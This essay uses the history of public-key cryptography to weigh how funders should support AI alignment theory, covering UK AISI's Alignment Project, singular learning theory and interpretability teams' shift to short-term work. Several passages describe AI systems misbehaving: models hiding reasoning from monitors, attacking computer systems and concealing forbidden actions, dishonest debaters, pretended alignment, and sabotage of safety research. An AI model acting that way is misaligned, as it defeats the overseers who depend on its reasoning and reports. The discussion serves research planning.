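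If the success rate were 80%, Runde would be far too pessimistic, but a chain of citations is weak evidence of use. If a patent cites a paper on circuits, which cites a survey, which mentions a theorem in its introduction, the theorem counts as connected even if the inventors could have managed without it. The method can also miss real uses. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman cited a textbook for Fermat's theorem, so the chain from their paper ends there instead of reaching Fermat. Patents are also a particularly poor record of mathematics, because much of it is hard to patent and GCHQ kept its discoveries secret. A better measure would be the share of theorems without which something useful would not exist or would have come much later, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

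Defenders of pure research have the strong reply that only a tiny share of it needs to prove useful. A venture capitalist expects most investments to fail and profits from the few that return a hundred times their cost. Similarly, if one theorem in a thousand leads to something like secure payments, it may pay for the other 999. Garzella makes a version of this argument in *Why basic research is important*, saying that pure mathematics finds a use "often enough" to be worth funding.

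The reply is sound in principle, but it makes the missing figure more important. Suppose a project costs $1 million and a success is worth $5 billion. If one project in 1,000 succeeds, the average return is $5 million per project, an excellent investment. If one in 10,000 succeeds, the average return is $500,000, and the funder loses half the money. Out of 100,000 projects, the first rate would produce 100 successes and the second would produce ten, so Rowlett could have found his seven examples under either rate.

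Research should also be credited only with the value it added. If codes or lattices would have filled RSA's role ten years later had RSA not existed, then the theorems behind RSA are worth ten years of earlier and more convenient security. That is still an enormous sum, but it is less than the whole value of online commerce, which the usual story credits to them.

Garzella has another argument that does not depend on the lottery. He writes that the useful output of basic research is the researcher's expertise. His example is the statistician Sumio Watanabe, who needed to understand a certain quantity from geometry for his theory of machine learning and asked Morihiko Saito, a pure mathematician. Saito had not defined the quantity in earlier papers, but did so in the work that followed. Watanabe needed someone who knew the area well enough to answer a new question.

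Cocks fits this description better than the story about Fermat, because GCHQ had lacked someone used to thinking about primes, not the theorem itself. Project Hindsight also pointed to education. More than 90% of the contributors for whom it had records held degrees in science or engineering, and the report suggested that a major benefit of undirected research was the knowledge people acquire as undergraduates, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations.

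If expertise is the main product of research, counting unused theorems understates the value of pure mathematics, because work on a theorem that nobody applies may still have trained someone like Cocks. But the argument also weakens the claim that research must have no aim in order to be useful. Applied work trains people too, and Cocks had left number theory because he wanted to do something useful sooner.

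Selection also makes mission-driven research look more successful than it was. Hindsight looked only at weapons that the military had gone on to develop, so its table of results omits directed research that failed. GCHQ's studies between 1970 and 1973 had a clear problem and capable people, but most accounts give them one sentence. Comparing curiosity with mission would require records of the failures of both, over the same period and at the same cost, which neither Hindsight nor TRACES collected.

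## What the case implies for funding alignment research

Hindsight and TRACES never collected records of failure, so research funders have to choose between projects without them. People who fund alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, also have to choose quickly. Many of them ask applicants for a theory of impact (also called a theory of change), an explicit account of how the research would lead to a practical benefit. Fermat could not have written one for his theorem about primes, so histories like his are an obvious argument against the requirement.

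### The argument from unforeseen uses

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Research often has important uses that nobody could have foreseen.
- Researchers can't describe a use that they don't foresee, so a funder who demands a theory of impact will turn such work away.
- Alignment may need some of this work.
- Funders of alignment research should therefore support some projects that have no theory of impact.

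Public-key cryptography shows that mathematical results can have unforeseen uses. Fermat, Hasse and Weil could not have guessed how cryptographers would use their results, and Schoof saw no use for his way of counting points, even though Koblitz and Miller needed it within two years. The claim that such uses often appear is harder to defend, because nobody knows how many comparable theorems have found no use.

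Very abstract research can have a theory of impact, so the premise about turning work away is only partly true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, does mostly mathematical work and lists what it still needs. One item is a way to handle real users' inputs, which are much less tidy than random bits. Another is a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs as good or bad. Once it has everything on the list, ARC hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model during training and flag a model that cheats or only pretends to be aligned. The plan may fail, but a funder can see how each theorem would contribute to it.

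Most of the people who brought number theory into cryptography could have written a theory of impact. Ellis, Diffie and Miller all had a use in mind before they had a method. A funder who required one would have excluded Fermat, Weil and Schoof, but almost no one who worked on public keys.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the unforeseen uses arrive in time and that the money would not do more good elsewhere. There was no deadline for finding a use for Fermat's theorem, but an alignment method that arrives ten years after the systems it was meant for may be worth very little.

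### Who makes the argument

Versions of this argument appear regularly on the online forums where alignment researchers discuss strategy. The examples usually come from physics and biology, not number theory. They include Newton, Darwin, and Richard Feynman, who escaped an unproductive period by playing with physics problems that seemed unimportant. Some versions cite Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who thought that scientists make faster progress when they choose problems they have reason to think they can solve, rather than those society finds most urgent. On this view, physics has advanced further than nutrition research partly because physicists were free to ignore practical questions.

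Supporters of curiosity-driven research admit that curiosity can lead a field astray. Virologists had excellent tools for studying molecules and paid less attention to how viruses travel through the air. One proposed compromise is to fund harmless curiosity-driven research freely and require a theory of impact only for work that could do damage, such as research that would also make AI systems more powerful. Number theorists never faced this problem in the same form, because a new theorem about primes did not hasten a danger that it might later help prevent.

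In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo defends open-ended work without appealing to any particular discovery, and distinguishes it from hiring people to pursue directions already mapped out. He thinks the most productive intellectual environments strongly encourage unusual ideas, and gives the early years of the forum LessWrong as an example. He also expects evidence from economics, sociology and politics to improve technical alignment work, because he thinks the same principles govern agents of every size. A funder who judged proposals by their closeness to current AI systems would probably reject a study of political institutions.

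*Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that defining some intuitive ideas about AI security mathematically could make problems tractable that now seem hopeless, as the concept of entropy did in the study of communication. Shannon defined entropy in that sense while working for a telephone company's laboratory, so his success is a better argument for stating practical problems well than for ignoring them.

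*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion, mentions number theory as one of the fields where AI might put people out of work.

Opponents complain that much alignment theory has too little contact with real AI systems. Deep learning, the technique behind those systems, advanced mainly through experiment and engineering, and opponents expect alignment to do the same. They also think time is short. Defenders reply that current experiments on deceptive AI test ideas that others worked out years earlier. This is a fair argument for thinking ahead, but most of those early ideas were arguments in ordinary English, so they don't show that mathematics in particular will be useful.

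The two sides also disagree about whom to hire. Some would choose a person fascinated by neural networks over one who mainly wants AI to go well, since fascination seems to predict discoveries. Others would choose the person with the practical aim, though they concede that such people often build on work others did out of curiosity. Funders also cannot fully rely on motive, because applicants can misreport it. Hellman suspected that his own arguments for cryptography were rationalisations of something he was going to do anyway. Funders who require a theory of impact may likewise be measuring how well applicants can justify a decision they have already made.

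### How far alignment resembles cryptography after 1970

Alignment researchers have a practical problem to solve, which Fermat did not, so their position is closer to GCHQ's in 1970 than to Fermat's in 1640. How close it is to GCHQ's depends on how precisely they can state that problem.

AISI's overall goals are still broad. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and for ways to design systems that don't try. Like the army's wish for a secure radio for every soldier, these goals describe a need without specifying what would meet it. Ellis turned the army's need into three tables and said exactly what each had to do.

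Some narrower alignment problems come closer to that standard. In a method called debate, developers train an AI system to argue about a question in front of a judge, under rules meant to make honest answers win. They hope a human can judge an argument about a subject too difficult for her to investigate alone. A known obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater an exponentially long time to find. Cryptographers rely on a similar imbalance, but in debate it helps the dishonest debater, and UK AISI asks for rules that would remove it.

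A complexity theorist could start work on that problem now. But AISI says that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on, and one of the unfinished items is a definition of honesty. The current theory is about correctness, which differs from honesty because an honest system can still be wrong.

Alignment research may also have less of the mathematics it needs than RSA did. Everything Rivest and his colleagues needed from number theory was in one textbook. AISI points out that standard learning theory guarantees that training will approach the best solution only for convex problems, where the error is shaped like a bowl and any route downhill leads to the bottom. The error of a neural network doesn't have this shape. Nobody can be sure whether an existing branch of mathematics covers neural networks well enough or somebody has to invent a new one.

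Alignment methods are also harder to test than ciphers. Williamson convinced himself in an evening that Cocks's cipher worked, but a theorem about alignment can be correct and still describe an idealised system unlike any that companies build. AISI proposes a test that resembles Adleman's role at MIT. One team deliberately gives a model bad goals, another applies an alignment method without knowing how the first team did it, and both see how much bad behaviour remains. The test works on today's models, but developers mostly want to know about future ones.

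Good average behaviour isn't enough either. The best proofs AISI hopes for would guarantee good behaviour in all but a small share of cases. A developer might tolerate one failure in a million if failures were random, but a capable system with bad goals could choose to fail when it would do the most harm. Diffie and Hellman saw a similar gap between typical and worst cases in NP-complete problems.

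### A toy calculation of lags

The theorems of Fermat and Euler were about two centuries old or more when they were first used in public-key cryptography. Once someone had posed the problem of public-key encryption, researchers at GCHQ took less than four years to apply the theorems to it, and researchers at MIT took less than one. A toy calculation shows how much the difference between centuries and years matters to a funder with a deadline.

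Suppose that a result is equally likely to be used for the first time in any year, however long it has gone unused. The lag before first use then follows an exponential distribution, and if the mean lag is m years, the chance of a use within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m). With a five-year deadline, that chance is about 10% for a mean lag of 50 years and about 81% for a mean lag of three years.

| Mean lag | Used within 18 months | Used within 5 years | Used within 20 years |
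|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 3% | 10% | 33% |
| 13 years | 11% | 32% | 79% |
| 3 years | 39% | 81% | 99.9% |

A slow project has to be worth more than eight times as much as a fast one to be an equally good bet with a five-year deadline, but only three times as much with a twenty-year deadline. So people who disagree about funding pure theory may do so because they disagree about how soon dangerous AI systems will arrive.

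A funder can improve the odds by backing many slow projects. If 20 projects each have a 10% chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. But that 10% holds only if every result eventually finds a use. If only one in a hundred ever does, the funder would need about 2,000 projects for similar odds.

A more serious problem with the invented figures is that the chance of finding a use for Fermat's theorem changed over time. It was close to zero for three centuries, when there were no computers and nobody wanted to exchange secrets with strangers, and it became high in the 1970s. The 50-year and three-year rows can therefore describe the same theorem, with the 50-year lag measured from its proof and the three-year lag from the question it helps to answer. A funder who wants short lags should look for well-posed questions, whatever style of mathematics they require.

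Three years is also an optimistic mean, because it comes from two quick successes. Shamir's question about using an email address as a public key took 17 years to answer well. In 1978 Rivest, Adleman and Michael Dertouzos asked whether a computer could calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and Craig Gentry found the first general method 31 years later, in 2009. Averaging these two lags with those of GCHQ and MIT gives about 13 years, which lowers the chance of success within five years to 32%. Including questions that nobody has answered would lower it further.

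### New theory, old theory or better questions

Depending on which part of the history a funder considers most important, it supports at least three different policies.

One option is to pay for new pure theory. Elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography are the best evidence for this, since they needed far deeper results than RSA did. But the theorems of Hasse, Weil and Minkowski went unused in cryptography for more than fifty years. Schoof's method found a use quickly because Miller was already looking for a new cryptosystem and happened to see his preprint. If a funder wants pure theory to be useful within a decade, it probably helps to have the theorists close to people with a practical problem, even if the theorists are not interested in it.

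Another policy is to pay mathematicians to apply existing theory to problems that someone has already posed. Cocks is the best example, and his work cost little. But GCHQ's other mathematicians had looked at the same problem for more than three years and failed, and nobody could have picked Cocks out in advance. A funder who follows this policy should expect to pay for many people who don't find anything.

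A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* writes that pointing people at the alignment problem doesn't seem to work, and that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving it. The contributor is unsure why, and wonders whether the researchers lack the right habits of mind or are not clever enough. This is one person's rough impression, but if it is right, the cause may be how people pose the problem. Patterson asked Cocks for a function that was easy to compute and hard to reverse. If he had asked for help delivering the army's keys, Cocks might not have thought of primes.

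That suggests paying for better questions. Ellis, Merkle and Diffie needed little money and no number theory to pose theirs, and others answered them within a few years. But good questions are hard to recognise. Merkle's teacher didn't understand his question, and a reviewer rejected it because it was outside the mainstream of cryptography. A panel that rewards well-defined problems in established fields could easily make the same mistake.

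Theorems, questions and people who can connect them are useless without each other, so a funder should spend most on whichever is scarcest. In 2025 UK AISI estimated that there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment, which implies a shortage of mathematicians. It also acknowledged that many problems are not yet concrete enough, which implies a shortage of good questions.

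### The Alignment Project

AISI is spending money on both. Its researchers take a proposed method, such as debate, and write a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. For debate, the sketch has to support four claims:

- Training really has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- Playing the game well really does require correct answers.
- The systems will keep behaving in the same way after training.
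- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Each claim has gaps, and AISI tries to turn them into separate problems in existing fields. It then looks for experts in those fields who have never worked on alignment and pays them to work on the problems. This is close to what Patterson did for Cocks, except that AISI does it deliberately and in public.

The money comes through the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Its research areas include complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cognitive science, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that UK AISI chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Many of the problems are about what an existing theory implies for a new situation. Economists, for instance, have several ways to model agents with limited reasoning.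 Most researchers so far have modelled these limits only as a shortage of computing power, so UK AISI asks whether the economists' models would change the predicted outcome of a debate between AI systems.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in thirteen of the applications. The £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, averages about £450,000 a project.

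Two of the projects apply old theory to new problems. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris study how rules and information shape people's behaviour, and are now applying this to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember. Designers can make an AI forget something on purpose, an option economists never had with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Ordinary optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from solutions they don't want.

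Four Canadian projects in the same programme draw on game theory, statistics and physics. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that each gets $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension.

UK AISI requires a theory of impact. According to its guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, assessors ask whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An actionable proposal has tangible outputs and outlines "pathways for impact". *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that a proposal must pass on every count. AISI helped shortlisted applicants improve their theory of change. But it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and it considers projects that tackle its broad goals without addressing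 a problem on its list.

These rules would have produced mixed results if applied to the history of public-key cryptography. Fermat would have failed on relevance. Diffie and Hellman would have passed easily by the time they wrote their 1976 paper. Ellis had a well-defined problem in 1970 but no method, so he might have failed on feasibility. Merkle could not have led a project as an undergraduate, because the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation.

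The terms of payment could discourage ambitious work more than the theory of impact does. Projects usually last between 6 and 24 months, and AISI pays monthly in arrears as researchers report on milestones. Under such terms, GCHQ's mathematicians would have reported more than three years of failure. A researcher who makes no progress on a hard problem has little to show, but could have met every milestone on an easier one. Over several funding rounds, this could fill a field with easy problems even if every applicant were sincere. AISI worries that researchers drift towards appealing or tractable problems and neglect more important ones.

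The fund doesn't pay for training either, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. That is sensible for a project of a year or two, but it means AISI relies on universities and other funders to pay for the years of study that researchers need first, as Cocks needed his in number theory. A fund that applies existing expertise can work very well for a while without adding to it, and its managers may not notice if the supply of experts is shrinking.

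The programme's future is uncertain. AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced that a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI still planned other academic grants.

### Singular learning theory

One theory AISI hopes to apply is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s. It uses algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, to explain what learning systems such as neural networks learn.

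Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors are small. Classical statistics assumes that there is one best setting and that the error rises in every direction around it. In a neural network, many settings give exactly the same output, so the best ones form lines and surfaces that can cross at points called singularities.

Two parameters, a and b, are enough to show the difference. Suppose that each lies between −1 and 1, and compare two ways of measuring the error:

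- In the bowl, the error is a² + b², which is zero only when a and b are both zero.
- In the cross, the model outputs a × b when the right answer is 0, so the error is (ab)². This is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross.

The table gives the share of all settings whose error is below a certain limit.

| Error below | Bowl | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
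| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter makes good settings a hundred times rarer in the bowl, but only about seven times rarer in the cross. Watanabe's theory measures this with a number called the learning coefficient, which is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the cross. If the limit is ε, the share of good settings shrinks roughly as ε to the power of the coefficient. The match is only rough because a logarithm also affects the share in the cross. Twice the coefficient acts as an effective number of parameters, so the cross behaves as if it had one parameter instead of two.

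Watanabe proved that, for one common kind of statistical learning, this coefficient determines how strongly the method favours a solution. Of two solutions that fit the data equally well, the method favours the one with the lower coefficient, because more settings near it are almost as good. This matters for alignment because two models can behave identically in training but differently afterwards, and it would be valuable to predict which one training will produce.

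To calculate the coefficient for complicated shapes, Watanabe needed a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964. Hironaka, who was working in pure geometry, showed that one can always untangle the crossings of such a shape by describing it in different coordinates. Watanabe applied the theorem more than thirty years later, and alignment researchers took up Watanabe's theory only in the 2020s.

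The researchers can estimate a local version of the coefficient around a model's current settings and track it during training. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether changes in this estimate could show that a model is about to become less honest, much as a change in a physical quantity can signal that water is about to freeze. Another tool measures how a model would respond to a small change in its training data. AISI asks whether researchers could use it to find which change would bring out a particular behaviour. That could help them discover when a model would misbehave, even if they don't understand the whole network.

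Singular learning theory is probably alignment's closest parallel to number theory, though nobody knows yet whether it will make AI systems safer. The parallel can support more than one funding policy. A supporter of pure research can point out that the theory depends on Hironaka's 1964 theorem. But no alignment funder could have paid for that theorem in 1964 and had it ready for use within five years. Watanabe already had a problem in statistics when he turned to geometry, and grants today pay people to take his theory one step further.

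### The turn towards quicker results

Some of the largest AI companies have moved away from open-ended research. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, spent years trying to understand them completely by dividing them into parts with a recognisable meaning and working out how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it had changed its priorities and now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

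Lindsey's main reason is that the problems already exist. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during such incidents, but they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning.

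Complete understanding has also proved difficult, while a less ambitious approach has worked better. A network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these into ordinary text. An autoencoder compresses data and then tries to rebuild the original, which shows how much information the compressed version kept. Here, the compressed version is a description in words. Earlier tools broke activations into simpler pieces, but only experts could interpret their complicated output. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of this sort, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

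Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that directly block safe AI and suit its skills, and it measures its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, recommends in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* using practical tasks on today's models as stand-ins for the problems that matter most.

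Both teams had years of experience with the research they cut back, so their decisions are stronger evidence than outsiders' opinions. But companies have their own reasons to prefer quick results. They have products to protect and incidents to explain, and they can't count on employing the same people in ten years. Anthropic also still supports theory. It is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, and Lindsey's team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

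The practical work also depends on earlier research. People who now build monitors learned what activations are like from attempts to explain them completely. By the toy calculation, even work with a mean lag of three years has only a 39% chance of proving useful within 18 months, so a team that strictly applied that limit would have to reject many projects that are not especially speculative. If most companies adopt short deadlines, public funders have a stronger reason to take a longer view.

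### When AI systems prove the theorems

All these comparisons assume that mathematics takes people a long time. That assumption has looked much less safe since November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. People debating funding for alignment theory have barely taken this into account.

If AI makes proofs faster to produce, stating problems well will take up a larger share of research time. Suppose a researcher needs one month to state a problem well and three years to solve it, so that stating it is less than 3% of the work. If AI cuts the solution time by 90%, the total falls from 37 months to less than five, and stating the problem becomes more than 20% of the work. This favours funding work on better questions. An AI system might also make the kind of connection Cocks made, because a model trained on most of the mathematical literature may be quicker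 than any one person to identify an old problem that resembles a new one.

Cheap proofs also lower the cost of producing pure theory in bulk, including the 2,000 speculative projects in the earlier example. The cost of finding uses for the results would not fall as fast, and thousands of new theorems a week could make the useful ones harder to find.

Mathematicians whose work AI takes over might move into alignment. One contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* guesses that some number theorists, analysts and combinatorialists might lose their jobs, but doubts that most mathematicians will. The same contributor doubts that directing people to alignment works. Koblitz and Miller came to cryptography from number theory, though both came because the problem interested them.

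AISI expects AI to do much of the work of aligning future AI, and wants to know which problems people can safely hand over. A system with bad goals could sabotage the research, and even an honest one could make mistakes. Mathematics offers some protection, because a computer can check a proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. But the check can't show that the theorem describes a real AI system or that its definitions capture what people meant. Riemann stated his hypothesis precisely in 1859, so everyone could agree on what a proof had to show. Alignment researchers don't yet have a comparably precise definition of honesty to give Claude.
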